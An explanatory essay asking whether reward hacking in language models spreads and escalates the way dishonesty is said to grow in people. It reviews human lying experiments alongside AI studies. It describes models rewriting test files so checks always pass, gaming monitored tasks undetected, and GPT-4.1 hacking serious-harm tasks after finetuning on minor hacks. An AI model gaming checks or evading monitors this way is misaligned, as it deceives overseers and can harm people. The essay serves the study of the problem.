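# Does specification gaming spread across tasks the way small dishonesty escalates in people?

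## What is being compared

Specification gaming is behaviour that meets the stated measure of success in a way the designer did not intend. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a student who copies a classmate's homework and gets a good mark for the right answers without learning anything. It also describes a robotic arm whose designers wanted it to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks.

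AI companies train language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, partly by rewarding them, and these models find the same kind of loopholes. A model that has learned a small cheat on one task may use it only there, or it may go on to cheat on other tasks or in more serious ways. Many people believe that human dishonesty grows this way. Scientific American's *Liar, Liar*, an article about a laboratory study of lying, describes the technology company Kurzweil Applied Intelligence, which began by booking sales that had not quite closed and was soon forging signatures, altering documents and recording millions of dollars in fake sales.

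To compare models with people, one has to know what counts as a violation in each case, and how researchers detect it.

### Proxy reward and true reward

Training by reward needs a score that a computer can calculate many thousands of times, called the proxy reward. The success the designer wants, called the true reward, is usually harder to measure. Reward hacking is specification gaming by a model that learns from reward, in which the model earns a high proxy reward but a low true reward. This is the usual term for models, though Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) list several closely related terms in their survey of the field, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, including reward gaming, reward overoptimisation and reward tampering. They trace the problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

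In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a small coding environment in which it is clear when the two rewards differ. The task is an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine a few given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, for example, 3 × 5 + 7 works. The model receives two files and can edit both. The file solution.py contains the puzzle and a blank for the answer, and test.py contains a short program that returns True if the answer is correct.

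An honest model writes a correct expression in the blank. A model can also replace the check in test.py with a line that always returns True, or change the target in solution.py to something easy. The proxy reward is 1 if test.py returns True and 0 otherwise. The true reward is 1 only if the expression solves the original puzzle, and training never uses it. Khalifa and colleagues count an attempt as reward hacking when its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0. An honest wrong answer scores 0 on both, so it doesn't count as a hack.

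Other definitions do not look at single attempts. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal one. It concerns policies, a policy being the rule by which a model chooses what to do. Write J(π, R) for the amount of reward R that policy π earns on average. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that moving from π to π′ raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one:

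J(π′, proxy) > J(π, proxy), while J(π′, true) < J(π, true).

Skalse and colleagues proved that hackable proxies are very hard to avoid. Across all possible policies, including those that choose partly at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant, and a policy can learn nothing from a constant reward. But a hackable proxy does not necessarily lead to a hack. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that hackability does not determine whether the policy that training produces performs well or badly.

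*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking by that outcome. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving for a driving program, under which proxy and true reward tend to rise and fall together. Reward hacking has occurred if a policy trained to optimise the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

These definitions can give different results for the same model. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 puzzles before training and never alters the tests. After training, it solves 50 and rewrites the tests for the other 50. Counting attempts gives 50 hacks, but comparing the model with its base policy shows no reward hacking, because true reward rose from 40 to 50. The count of attempts is more useful here because finding out whether cheating spreads requires counting acts of cheating.

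None of these definitions mentions intent. Krakovna and colleagues attribute gaming to a misspecified task rather than to a flaw in the learning algorithm, and they regard it as a good sign when the only aim is to find out how good the algorithm is. A liar, by contrast, knows the truth and reports something else. A language model that rewrites a test gets the same score whether or not it represents the act as forbidden. The difference matters because several explanations of why dishonesty grows in people start from the person knowing they have done wrong.

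### How a model learns to cheat

Supervised finetuning further trains a model to imitate example answers. A developer collects prompts with answers written by people or a stronger model, then adjusts the model's weights (the internal numbers that determine its output) to make those answers more probable. This adjustment doesn't use a score. If some of the examples contain hacks, the model learns to imitate those too. This can happen by accident, because developers often keep only examples that pass a test, as Khalifa and colleagues did with answers from a stronger model, and an answer that disables the test also passes. Researchers also include hacks on purpose, because training on examples of cheating is a quick way to produce a model that cheats.

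Reinforcement learning is training that makes a model's own high-scoring attempts more likely. The developer supplies tasks and a way to score them, but no answers. In one common version, the model makes several attempts at the same task, and the algorithm compares each score with the group's average. If a pass scores 1, a failure scores 0, and two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25. The two passes are 0.75 above average and become more likely, while the six failures are 0.25 below it and become less likely. Scores can come from a program such as test.py, an AI judge, or a reward model, which is a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. The algorithm receives only the score, so it rewards a pass from disabling the test as much as a pass from solving the puzzle. However, reinforcement learning cannot strengthen an act that the model never tries.

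Expert iteration lies between the two. For each task the model makes several attempts, say five, and a scorer picks the best one. The developer finetunes the model on these attempts, then repeats the cycle with the updated model. Reward determines which attempts the model trains on, but the training itself is plain imitation. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that in 100 attempts at a puzzle a model solves it 20 times, rewrites the test twice and fails 78 times. If the developer discards the failures, two of the remaining 22 attempts are hacks. A model that imitated those 22 perfectly would go from hacking in 2% of its attempts to hacking in about 9%. If the model can't solve a puzzle honestly, every attempt the developer keeps for that puzzle is a hack.

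After training a model by any of these methods, researchers can test it on a held-out task, meaning one they kept out of training. The model's behavior on that task is the main evidence on whether specification gaming spreads.

### How laboratories measure dishonesty in people

In Countdown-Code, a program compares every attempt with the truth. Experimenters who study people often deliberately forgo such a check, because a participant who might get caught has a non-moral reason to be honest. *The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) pooled 565 experiments of four standard designs. In all of them, the participant knows something that the person who determines the payment does not, and can earn more by reporting it falsely.

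The die-roll task comes from *Lies in Disguise* (Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, 2008). Each participant rolled a die in private and entered the number on a screen. A 1 paid one Swiss franc, a 2 paid two, and so on up to five francs for a 5, while a 6 paid nothing. The instructions invited participants to roll again as often as they liked, to check that the die was fair, but every screen reminded them that only the first roll counted. Nobody could catch an individual liar, because the experimenters stayed out of the room and the number left showing on the die might have come from a later roll. Honest reports across the group would fall evenly on the six numbers and pay 2.50 francs on average, so a surplus of 5s and a shortage of 6s would show that some people had lied.

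Coin-flip tasks work in the same way with two outcomes. If heads wins money and 75% of participants report heads, rather than the 50% expected by chance, then about half of those who threw tails must have lied. The die also allows partial lies, since someone who rolled a 1 can report a 3 instead of the number that pays most. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi tested several versions of the die-roll task. In one, a second participant received whatever remained of the five francs, so that a lie had a victim. In another, participants took their winnings in coins from an envelope, then sealed the envelope and dropped it into a box, so that the experimenters could not learn what a given person had claimed.

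Self-scored puzzles depend on skill rather than luck. In the matrix task, each puzzle is a grid of twelve numbers, two of which add up to exactly 10.00, such as 4.56 and 5.44. Time runs out before most people finish, and participants then count their own solutions and pay themselves accordingly. Researchers can detect cheating by checking the answers of a randomly chosen control group and comparing the results with what the self-scoring group reports. They can also put a hidden code on each person's answer sheet and claim slip, so that the two can be matched. *How often do you cheat?* describes a variant with unsolvable puzzles, where any claim to have solved one is false. False claims aren't always lies, since people also miscount or wrongly believe they have found a pair, as Gerlach and colleagues point out.

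In advice games, one player knows more than the other. In the standard form, the sender–receiver game, the sender sees what options A and B would pay each player and sends a message such as "Option A will earn you more money." The receiver, who does not see the payments, then chooses. The option that is better for the sender is usually worse for the receiver, so a sender who wants the larger share has to lie, and the experimenter can see each lie.

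A study by the neuroscientists Neil Garrett and Tali Sharot with colleagues, described in Scientific American, used a task suited to testing whether dishonesty grows. Participants looked at a large picture of a jar of pennies for three seconds and advised a partner on how much money was in it. The partner was an actor, who participants believed would see only a smaller picture for one second. At first, both did best if the advice was accurate, which gave the researchers an honest estimate for each jar. The rules then changed without the partner's knowledge, and in one condition the participant earned more the further the partner overestimated. The researchers measured dishonesty as the difference between the new advice and the honest estimate, and could track it over 60 presentations of the jar.

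What a task can reveal about spread depends partly on whether it identifies individuals. A private die roll can show that a group lies more in its second session than in its first, but not whether the same people lied both times. The matrix task with hidden codes, the sender–receiver game and the penny jar can identify individual liars, or come close, but they require an observer. The tasks may also measure different things. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, objected to the pooled analysis by Gerlach and colleagues, arguing that scores from such different tasks cannot be meaningfully compared or combined. Gerlach and colleagues acknowledge that the four designs may capture different facets of dishonesty. Comparisons between model behaviors raise a similar problem, since a 10% rate of test rewriting and a 10% rate of flattery are not measurements on a common scale.

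### Four patterns and the experiments they need

Writers on the "slippery slope" often treat several patterns as one. *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?*, for example, defines the moral slippery slope as a tendency to repeat and escalate unethical behaviour. But a person can repeat unethical behaviour without escalating it, and the two patterns need different evidence.

**Repetition** is the same violation becoming more frequent in the same setting. For example, a model rewrites test.py for a growing share of its arithmetic puzzles, or a participant overstates the contents of the jar more and more often. To detect it, researchers present one task many times and hold everything else constant, especially the incentive. The rate could still rise because people notice the loophole late or gradually learn that nobody checks. An experiment can rule this out by explaining the loophole fully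 at the start.

**Escalation** means that minor violations make more serious ones more likely. Testing for it requires comparing gradual with abrupt exposure, because large offences that follow small ones might have happened anyway. *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* reports experiments in which some participants could engage in severe corruption directly, while others first went through minor forms of it. If corruption escalates, severe corruption should be more common in the gradual condition. Researchers can make the same comparison with models by exposing one copy to a series of increasingly serious hacks and another to only the most serious one, with the same amount of training for both.

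Escalation also requires a scale of seriousness. In people, the scale can be the money taken, the harm to a victim, or how far a statement is from the truth. For models, Wang and colleagues rank hacks by what the model exploits. From lowest to highest, the levels are surface features that graders like, such as length or flattery; faked reasoning; manipulation of the judge; and interference with the environment, which includes rewriting tests. This order may not match a ranking by harm. Flattering a patient who is wrong about a medicine could do more damage than disabling the test for an arithmetic puzzle.

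**Transfer** occurs when learning a violation in one setting makes violations more likely in another. Suppose a model learns to rewrite tests and afterwards flatters the grader of an essay more than it used to. The hacks may have caused the change, but so may the training itself, because further training on any narrow task can weaken habits the model acquired earlier. To separate the two causes, one copy of the model practises on puzzles with an editable test.py, and another practises on the same puzzles with the file locked. Only the difference between the two copies on the held-out essay task counts as transfer. The equivalent for people is a control group that works through the same first task with no opportunity to cheat.

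**Emergent misalignment** is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. For example, a model that had learned to rewrite tests might give a user callous advice in an ordinary conversation. Unlike transferred reward hacking, this misbehaviour need not raise any score. To tell the two apart, researchers need tasks where cheating cannot earn more reward, either because there is none to earn or because the honest answer scores highest. A model that has only learned to pursue reward should behave well on such tasks, so if it behaves badly, the training has changed something other than its pursuit of reward.

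Real cases can fit more than one description. An office worker who goes from padding expenses to forging a client's signature has both escalated and changed setting. If an experiment varies severity and setting together, researchers cannot tell which of them mattered.

### The selection problem

Past cheating can predict future cheating even when nobody has changed. Suppose 100 people play two rounds of a game in which they can cheat. Thirty of them always cheat when they can, and the other 70 never do. The same 30 people cheat in both rounds, so cheating in the first round perfectly predicts cheating in the second, even though the experience of cheating had no effect on anyone.

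Economists and criminologists have long known this difficulty. The economist James Heckman used the term "spurious state dependence" for cases where an earlier experience appears to cause a later one only because it is a proxy for lasting differences between people that the researcher has not measured. In criminology, *Population Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Nagin and Paternoster, 2000) discusses the same two possible explanations for the correlation between past and present offending. People may have lasting differences in their inclination to offend (population heterogeneity), or offending and its consequences may change them (state dependence).

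Observing the same two rounds more carefully would not show whether the first cheat led to the second. Suppose that in a second population of 100, 20 people always cheat, 70 never do, and 10 cheat in round one and then cheat in round two only because they cheated in round one. The records would look the same as before, with the same 30 people cheating in both rounds.

Random assignment makes it possible to tell the two populations apart. A coin flip decides whether each person has an opportunity to cheat in the first round or has every answer checked by the experimenter. In the second round, everyone can cheat. In the population of fixed types, about 15 people in each group of 50 cheat in round two. In the other population, about 15 of those who had the early opportunity cheat in round two, compared with about 10 of those who did not. The difference of five is the effect of having cheated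 before.

A controlled comparison is easier to run with models than with people, because researchers can copy a model exactly and train the copies differently, for example by closing a loophole for one and leaving it open for the other. The copies start out identical, but chance affects training, so a careful experiment repeats each run several times. Comparisons between models from different companies have a selection problem. If one model rewrites tests and also deceives its users while another does neither, the rewriting may have led to the deception, or both may come from how the company trained the model.

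### The argument by analogy

The case for expecting models to follow the path that people are said to follow can be set out in four premises:

1. A minor violation earns a reward.
2. The reward strengthens something more general than that particular act.
3. The general thing also covers graver acts, or acts in other settings.
4. Nothing checks it before those acts occur.

If all four premises hold, graver or more widespread violations become more likely. The argument is appealing because it applies equally to a clerk and a language model, but this generality is also a weakness, because the premises don't specify what the "something more general" is.

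The first premise, that the behavior is rewarded, is the easiest to accept. In reinforcement learning, a hack that passes the test is rewarded by construction. The premise is less certain for people, who may get the money but feel bad enough about it that the act as a whole is not rewarding.

Most of the disagreement concerns the second premise. A reward might strengthen only the exact act, such as putting one particular line into one particular file. Possible broader effects in people include a weaker emotional reaction to lying, a changed idea of what sort of person one is, and a practised excuse. Such excuses are part of what the psychologist Albert Bandura called moral disengagement, the ways people switch off self-condemnation for acts they think wrong. For models, Wang and colleagues propose that the model learns a general strategy of treating the evaluator as separate from the task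 and satisfying the evaluator where that is easier. In the extreme case, the model would become a "general reward hacker", which exploits flaws in scoring wherever it finds them. The reward might also strengthen a persona, a stable pattern of character that a model displays across contexts.

The scope of the third premise depends on which candidate is right. A strategy of satisfying evaluators should appear where there is an evaluator and not in casual conversation, while a bad persona could appear anywhere. If the cause is a dulled emotional reaction, dishonesty should grow with practice, and someone who meets a large temptation for the first time should resist it better than someone who has already given in to smaller ones. The same rise in cheating could therefore occur in people and in models for unrelated reasons, and there would then be no particular reason to expect a remedy that worked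 on one to work on the other.

The fourth premise is about circumstances, which can keep a small violation from leading to larger ones. People have consciences, colleagues and auditors, and sometimes a small offence frightens the offender into honesty. A model is usually trained on more than the tasks with loopholes, including training that penalises deceit, and developers may monitor what it does. These checks can fail, but a violation may lead to much more in an experiment that leaves them out than it does in practice.

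## Escalation in people: does small dishonesty lead to larger?

Many accounts of fraud describe a small beginning. Bernard Madoff, whose investment fraud cost his clients billions of dollars, reportedly told his secretary that a person starts by taking a few hundred or a few thousand dollars and it then "snowballs into something big". *The slippery slope of dishonesty* (Engelmann and Fehr, 2016), a commentary on the research, opens with his remark. Such stories are weak evidence, because few people write about those who took a few hundred dollars and stopped. A fraud can also grow even if the fraudster changes little, because someone who pays old investors with new investors' money has to keep finding more investors.

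Experiments can remove these complications, and psychologists have run several since about 2015. Their results conflict.

### Lies about a jar of pennies

The best-known experiment is the penny-jar task, in which participants advise a partner on how much money a jar holds. The first experiment in *The brain adapts to dishonesty* (Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues, 2016) had usable data from 55 participants, who each went through four blocks of 60 jars. One block rewarded accuracy, to establish the honest estimates, and the other three varied who gained if the partner overestimated.

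In the first of these three blocks, an overestimate paid the participant, while the partner earned more for accuracy. Participants exaggerated by £7.11 on average, for jars that held between £15 and £35. When an overestimate paid both players, the average exaggeration was £12.84. When it paid only the partner and cost the participant money, participants hardly lied. Over the 60 jars, lies grew only in the two blocks where they paid the participant.

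The third block is a poor comparison because there was almost no lying in it to grow. Garrett and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, with 25 usable participants, in which a lie benefited one player and left the other's pay unchanged. People lied for themselves and for their partner at similar levels to begin with, but only the self-serving lies grew significantly. Tiredness or boredom should have affected both kinds of lie. Self-serving lies also grew in the half of the blocks that rewarded underestimates, which rules out a general drift towards larger numbers.

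The researchers also tried to stop participants from learning that lies paid. The reward available for each jar varied at random, participants never saw what they had earned, and they expected payment for only one jar, drawn at the end. Participants don't seem to have planned the escalation, either. When asked about their strategy, many in the first experiment said they had overestimated, but none said they had done so by gradually larger amounts.

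This experiment is good evidence that self-serving lies can grow over an hour or so of repeated opportunities, but weaker evidence that the early lies caused the later ones. Everyone could lie from the first jar, and the researchers did not randomly assign anyone to stay honest for the first 30. Participants might have become bolder simply because they got used to the task and to a partner who never objected. The experiment also did not compare a gradual path to a large lie with an abrupt one, so it shows more clearly that repeated lies grew than that small lies lead to larger ones.

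### The signal in the amygdala

Twenty-five of the 55 participants in the first experiment did the task in a brain scanner that used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect measure of brain activity. To decide which brain areas to examine, Garrett and colleagues searched a database of 11,406 imaging studies for areas whose activity is associated with emotion. The resulting map consisted mostly of the amygdala, a small structure on each side of the brain.

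The signal there did not simply fall as the block went on. What changed was its relation to lying. When lies served the participant at the partner's expense, an exaggeration of a given size went with a stronger signal early in the block than late in it. Garrett and colleagues then asked whether this fading predicted behaviour from one jar to the next. For each jar *t* they divided the signal by the size of the lie, which gave a signal per pound, and compared two quantities:

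- the fall in signal per pound: signal(*t* − 1) / lie(*t* − 1) − signal(*t*) / lie(*t*)
- the growth of the next lie: lie(*t* + 1) − lie(*t*)

Larger falls tended to be followed by larger increases in the next lie (p = 0.021). The current lie, lie(*t*), appears in both quantities, so arithmetic alone could explain some of the correlation. To check this, the researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times, each time matching one participant's brain data with another's behaviour. More than 95% of these mismatched runs did not reproduce the pattern.

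Tali Sharot, the study's senior author, explained the result to Scientific American using the example of cheating on taxes. She said people feel bad the first time they cheat, which holds them back. By the next time they have adapted, so the feeling restrains them less and they may lie more.

However, the experiment did not measure whether anyone felt bad. The amygdala responds to many emotional situations, including pleasant ones, so a weaker signal does not show which feeling weakened, or whether any did. Garrett and colleagues called their interpretation speculative. They argued against the idea that a pleasant thrill was wearing off, because the nucleus accumbens, a region more closely linked to positive feeling, showed no similar pattern. But the weaker signal could still reflect something other than reduced guilt, since lying might have become less novel or less tense while participants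 still thought it just as wrong.

Engelmann and Fehr accepted that the data fit a blunted emotional response but wanted better evidence. They suggested recording bodily arousal as people adapt to lying, since arousal should fall if the emotion does, and asking people whether they notice their standards slipping. Another neuroscientist, Tom Johnstone, told Scientific American that the imaging result needed replication in a larger sample. Even a solid replication would not establish cause, because the researchers measured the signal without manipulating it.

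### Gradual and abrupt temptation

Testing for escalation requires comparing gradual with abrupt exposure, which the penny-jar experiment did not do. Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues (2015) made this comparison in four studies in *The Slippery Slope*. *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?* describes one of their tasks, in which people solved matrix puzzles over three rounds for rising rewards and could overstate their scores. The share who lied rose from round to round.

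The rise alone proves little, because the reward for lying rose as well. Welsh and colleagues' comparison with people who faced an abrupt jump in temptation is more informative. They found more cheating when the temptation grew in steps, and they think small steps make each act easier to excuse. The business school UNC Kenan-Flagler's announcement of the study, *Caution small ethical lapses lead to a slippery slope*, quotes Lisa Ordóñez on excuses such as "No one got hurt" or "Everyone does it". *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) also cites the study in its literature review for the idea that gradual change helps people disengage morally.

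Cheating in these experiments was also fairly easy to prevent. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, researchers in one experiment stopped it by having participants think about risks and bad outcomes just before they could cheat.

Nils Köbis and colleagues at VU Amsterdam found the opposite in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017). Participants played the chief executive of a company competing against a rival, and a public official could favour one side when the two tied. The game had two conditions (Scientific American, *Leaping into Corruption*). In the "slippery slope" condition, players could offer the official a small bribe and then a big one, which bought an unfair advantage in all later ties. In the "steep cliff" condition, they could offer the big bribe straight away. In the first experiment, 86 students played a version in which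 the small bribe was a banquet and the big one a vacation (Jacobs, *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior*).

Across four experiments, Köbis and colleagues found that the big bribe was more common when the opportunity came all at once than when it came gradually. The payoffs were the same, so a bigger prize could not explain the difference. The players' judgements of how wrong the acts were could not explain it either. The Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up* reports the researchers' explanation that people may be drawn to a rare chance to collect the whole benefit in a single act. The gradual route also requires two corrupt decisions, and a person can back out at either.

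The results may conflict because the tasks differ. Overstating a puzzle score is private, and people can tell themselves they miscounted. If the reward rises gradually, there is no point at which they clearly become a cheat. A bribe can't be explained away like this, and even the small one in Köbis's game is obviously a bribe. Gradual exposure might therefore make people more likely to commit ambiguous offences and less likely to commit obvious ones. This would reconcile the two sets of results, but it is a guess made after the fact. To test it, researchers would have to vary both how ambiguous the offence is and how gradually participants are led to it in one experiment.

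### Repeated lying that does not grow

If practice alone made people more dishonest, lying should increase in most tasks that offer many chances to lie. Reis, Pfister and Foerster (2022), in *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, ran three experiments with private die rolls, mainly to test whether lying takes mental effort. Participants had to remember a string of letters during each roll. The researchers also looked at whether lying increased over the many rolls each participant made.

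In the first experiment, 40 people each made 90 rolls and expected one eurocent per point, provided they remembered the letters. Honest reports would average 3.5. The actual average was 3.82 in the first half and 3.70 in the second, so the surplus over honest reporting fell from 0.32 to 0.20 points. The fall just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052), so it is not firm evidence of a decline. But any increase was probably very small, since a 95% confidence interval calculated from the published figures runs from a fall of about 0.24 points to almost exactly no change.

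Reis and colleagues suspected that their pay rule explained the difference from the penny-jar experiment. They had added up the winnings from every roll, whereas Garrett and colleagues had promised to pay for one jar picked at random. People who watch their winnings accumulate might tire of small extra gains. The second experiment, with 46 people, used both rules. They predicted that lying would decline when every roll counted and hold steady when only one did, but it did not change significantly under either rule. A third experiment, with 66 people, again found no significant change, whether lies increased a gain or reduced a loss.

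These experiments did not closely replicate the penny-jar task. Reis and colleagues acknowledge that the memory task might have suppressed growth in lying, and they chose their sample sizes to detect an effect of memory load, not a trend over time. But if lies generally tend to grow with practice, they should also grow when the task uses dice instead of jars, and in these experiments they did not.

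Mulder and van Dijk (2020), in *Moral Rationalization Contributes More Strongly to Escalation of Unethical Behavior*, let people choose between larger and smaller lies. In their third study, 109 business students played an advice game with ten ways of dividing €50. Option A gave everything to the other player, option J gave everything to the student, and each option in between gave the student more than the one before. The student told the other player which option would earn that player the most. Only "A" was true, and each later letter was a bigger lie in the student's favour. Each student played twice, with different partners.

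About 85% of the students lied in the first round, and 68% of those liars sent the same message in the second. The most popular lie was option F, which split the money almost equally but slightly in the student's favour. About one student in ten told the biggest lie, and that share barely changed between rounds. Every student who told the truth in the first round did so again in the second.

Mulder and van Dijk count a repeated lie of the same size as a form of escalation, "at the same intensity level". In the ordinary sense, the 68% did not escalate. Their lies stayed the same size, which is also what one would expect if people differ in how much they are prepared to lie. Across the whole group, the paper reports slightly smaller lies in the second round (p = 0.08), although the two averages it prints show an increase and may have been swapped. The share of honest messages rose from 15%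 to 19%, which fits a small decline in lying. Between the rounds, each student had to write an argument for or against lying as part of an experiment on rationalisation, so the game did not test undisturbed repetition.

### Pay and the last chance to cheat

*How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?* reports three recent studies on the question of pay, which used 20 throws of a computerised die. The researchers told participants that a programming fault prevented the computer from storing their first throw, so participants wrote it down by hand. The computer did store it, so the researchers could identify individual lies.

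In the first study, 38 students expected to be paid for one random round and another 38 for the total of all 20. Lying increased over the rounds in the first group, while in the second it rose at first and then fell. A statistical model that followed individual participants confirmed that the two groups changed differently. But the initial rise in the curves is less informative than it looks, because the researchers set the lying rate to zero at "round 0", before anyone had played, and made each curve start there. Any lying in the first rounds therefore produces a rise.

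The other two studies paid everyone the total and varied how satisfied people were with their pay. In the second, 65 students received a basic fee of 8 yuan on top of their winnings and 65 received none. Those without the fee told an average of 3.43 lies in 20 rounds, compared with 1.51 for those with it. A straight line fitted to the lying rate in each round rises from about 11% to 22% for the group without the fee and falls slightly for the group with it. But that line was fitted to each group's 20 round averages. In a model that followed individuals, round had no significant effect, and the groups did not differ significantly in how their lying changed. The third study, with 128 students, tied the basic fee to what each person considered ideal pay, and the same kind of model did show a difference between the groups (p < 0.05).

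The best-supported result is that poorly paid people lied more. It is plausible that lying also grows when people feel underpaid, but this is less certain because the result depends on the analysis in one of the two studies. The role of the pay rule is also uncertain, because Reis and colleagues varied it within the same people and found no effect on the trend.

Cheating can also rise because people know their last chance is coming, which can look like escalation. *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?* describes an earlier 20-round experiment by Effron and colleagues in which cheating did not increase until the final round, when people realised they had one chance left. The increase had to do with the approaching end of the experiment, not the effects of earlier cheating. This could distort any short experiment that compares its last round with its first. It is less of a problem when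 comparing gradual and abrupt temptation, because both groups reach the last round at the same time.

### Small requests and graded shocks

People often cite two older lines of research in support of the slippery slope, although neither is about dishonesty. The first is on the foot-in-the-door technique, making a small request before a large one. Freedman and Fraser (1966) asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly road-safety sign in their front gardens. About 17% agreed when this was the first request, compared with 76% of those who had earlier been asked to display a tiny sign on the same subject.

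Later experiments rarely found effects as large. A meta-analysis by Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984) found a small average effect, a correlation of about 0.1. If half of all people agree to the large request, that correlation means about 55% agree after a small request and about 45% without one. Unlike the penny-jar experiment, these experiments choose at random who is asked to take the small first step. They show that one act can make a larger act of the same kind more likely. But the acts are usually helpful or harmless, so people have no guilt to overcome, and someone else has to ask for the second act.

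The second example is Stanley Milgram's research on obedience in the early 1960s. An experimenter told participants to give a man in another room an electric shock for each wrong answer and to move up one switch each time. The 30 switches ran from 15 to 450 volts. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 participants continued to 450 volts. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) pooled 21 versions with 740 participants and found that 43.6% did.

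The small steps in Milgram's experiments are an obvious explanation for why people obeyed, since a person who has just given 285 volts has no clear reason to refuse 300. Milgram never tested this explanation. All his participants started with the low switches, so nobody knows how many would have obeyed an order to begin at 450 volts. Another version of the experiment suggests that the orders mattered a great deal and that graded steps are not enough on their own. When participants could choose the level of each shock, only one of 40 went to the top, even though they had the same switches and just as many opportunities.

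People also noticed some of the steps. Packer (2008) combined eight versions of Milgram's obedience experiment and found that participants who refused to continue were most likely to do so at 150 volts, when the victim first demanded to be let out. That step raised the voltage no more than the others did, but the victim's demand changed what it meant to continue, much as the meaning of an act changes when a generous estimate becomes an unmistakable bribe.

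### How large and how dependable the effect is

Engelmann and Fehr describe the growth of lies in the penny-jar experiment as "small but gradual". The correlation between the number of jars seen and the average lie was high, at 0.66 when the partner lost and 0.83 when both players gained, but these correlations use averages across all 55 participants, which smooth out the differences between people. The published test statistics imply that, relative to those differences, average growth was roughly 0.45 standard deviations when the partner lost and 0.3 when both gained. If growth followed a bell curve, about a third of participants would have lied by the same amount or less as they went on. Even at the last jar, the average lie was far below the largest the task allowed.

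The effect also does not appear reliably. Self-serving lies grew in both penny-jar experiments and in some of the dice groups with random or low pay, but not in the three experiments by Reis and colleagues or, on average, in the advice game. Most samples were small, and most participants were students who spent about an hour or less on the task. Escalation over months or years, as in a workplace, could be stronger or work differently.

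Dishonesty research as a whole has had trouble with replication, and in one case with its data. Dan Ariely, a co-author of the penny-jar paper, also co-wrote a 2012 paper which reported that people are more honest when they sign a declaration at the top of a form rather than at the bottom. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020), co-written by Ariely and the other original authors, reported that the result did not replicate. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021, after Data Colada presented evidence that data in one of its experiments had been fabricated.

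That retraction does not cover the penny-jar study, which used different data. Neil Garrett collected the data, and he and Sharot analyzed them. The University of East Anglia's record of the Garrett and colleagues paper, last modified in October 2022, shows no correction or retraction, although a university record is weaker evidence than a notice from the journal. The studies that found little or no growth are easier to check. Reis and colleagues registered their plans in advance and published their data, and Mulder and van Dijk also published their data.

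The evidence is weakest for the main claim in the stories about Madoff and Kurzweil, that minor offences make serious ones more likely. Only Welsh and colleagues and Köbis and colleagues compared leading people to the same larger offence gradually and abruptly, and they reached opposite conclusions. The experiments support little more than the claim that self-serving lies grow modestly in some tasks and under some pay rules.

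## Escalation in models: from minor to serious reward hacks

Researchers can train a model on minor cheating and then test whether it has become more likely to cheat seriously, whereas psychologists can only give people opportunities to cheat and watch what they do. Dunn and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises to high-harm reward hacking*, ran this test on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. After training on minor reward hacks, the model committed serious ones far more often. Whether this amounts to a slippery slope depends on how the researchers built the tasks and what they compared.

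### Tasks graded by harm

Dunn and colleagues had another OpenAI model, o3, write 8,993 tasks. Each task describes a job and a set of commands, and the model under test responds once with the commands to run. In one task, the model pilots a drone that looks for hot spots after a warehouse fire.

Every prompt begins by telling the model that it is undergoing reinforcement learning, then explains how its score will be calculated, including what information the scoring uses and ignores. The drone task, for example, gives a point for each hot spot in the thermal images, and the drone carries a torch that could start a new fire. The prompt doesn't point out this loophole, but it contains enough information for the model to find it. It also makes clear that lighting a fire is forbidden, so a model that does so isn't simply following instructions. Few real training tasks explain their scoring like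 this. Dunn and colleagues included the explanation to imitate a future model that knows how its training works.

The tasks cover five levels of harm. A "very minor" hack might send an unauthorised notification to a few phone users, a "serious" one might involve a forged eviction notice, and the top level includes murder. Some tasks are unmonitored. In the others, the model loses points if checks detect misconduct, so a hack improves its score only if it goes unnoticed.

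A language model also turned hackable tasks into non-hackable versions, changing as little as possible. In the non-hackable versions, either the checks always catch a hack or no forbidden act earns more than the best honest answer. These versions make it possible to distinguish a model that pursues reward from one that behaves badly in general.

Since a language model wrote both the tasks and the code that grades the answers, some were bound to be faulty. Independent contractors checked 50 of the tasks. They counted a task as sound if it was hackable or non-hackable as intended and its grading code was accurate enough to trust. Of the 25 hackable tasks, 22 were sound (88%), compared with only 16 of the 25 non-hackable ones (64%). Because the sample was small, the true share of sound hackable tasks could plausibly be from about 70% to 96%. The contractors also rated harm on a scale from 1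 to 5. Tasks intended as very minor averaged 2.2 and those intended as very serious averaged 4.1, so Dunn and colleagues call them simply "minor" and "serious".

### What changed after training

Dunn and colleagues finetuned GPT-4.1 on about 750 minor-harm tasks, half of them monitored. Each task came with one example answer that earned the highest possible reward, by hacking if the task allowed it. They then tested the model on monitored tasks with serious harm, about 300 of them hackable. The share of these hackable tasks that GPT-4.1 successfully hacked rose from 28% before finetuning to 78% after.

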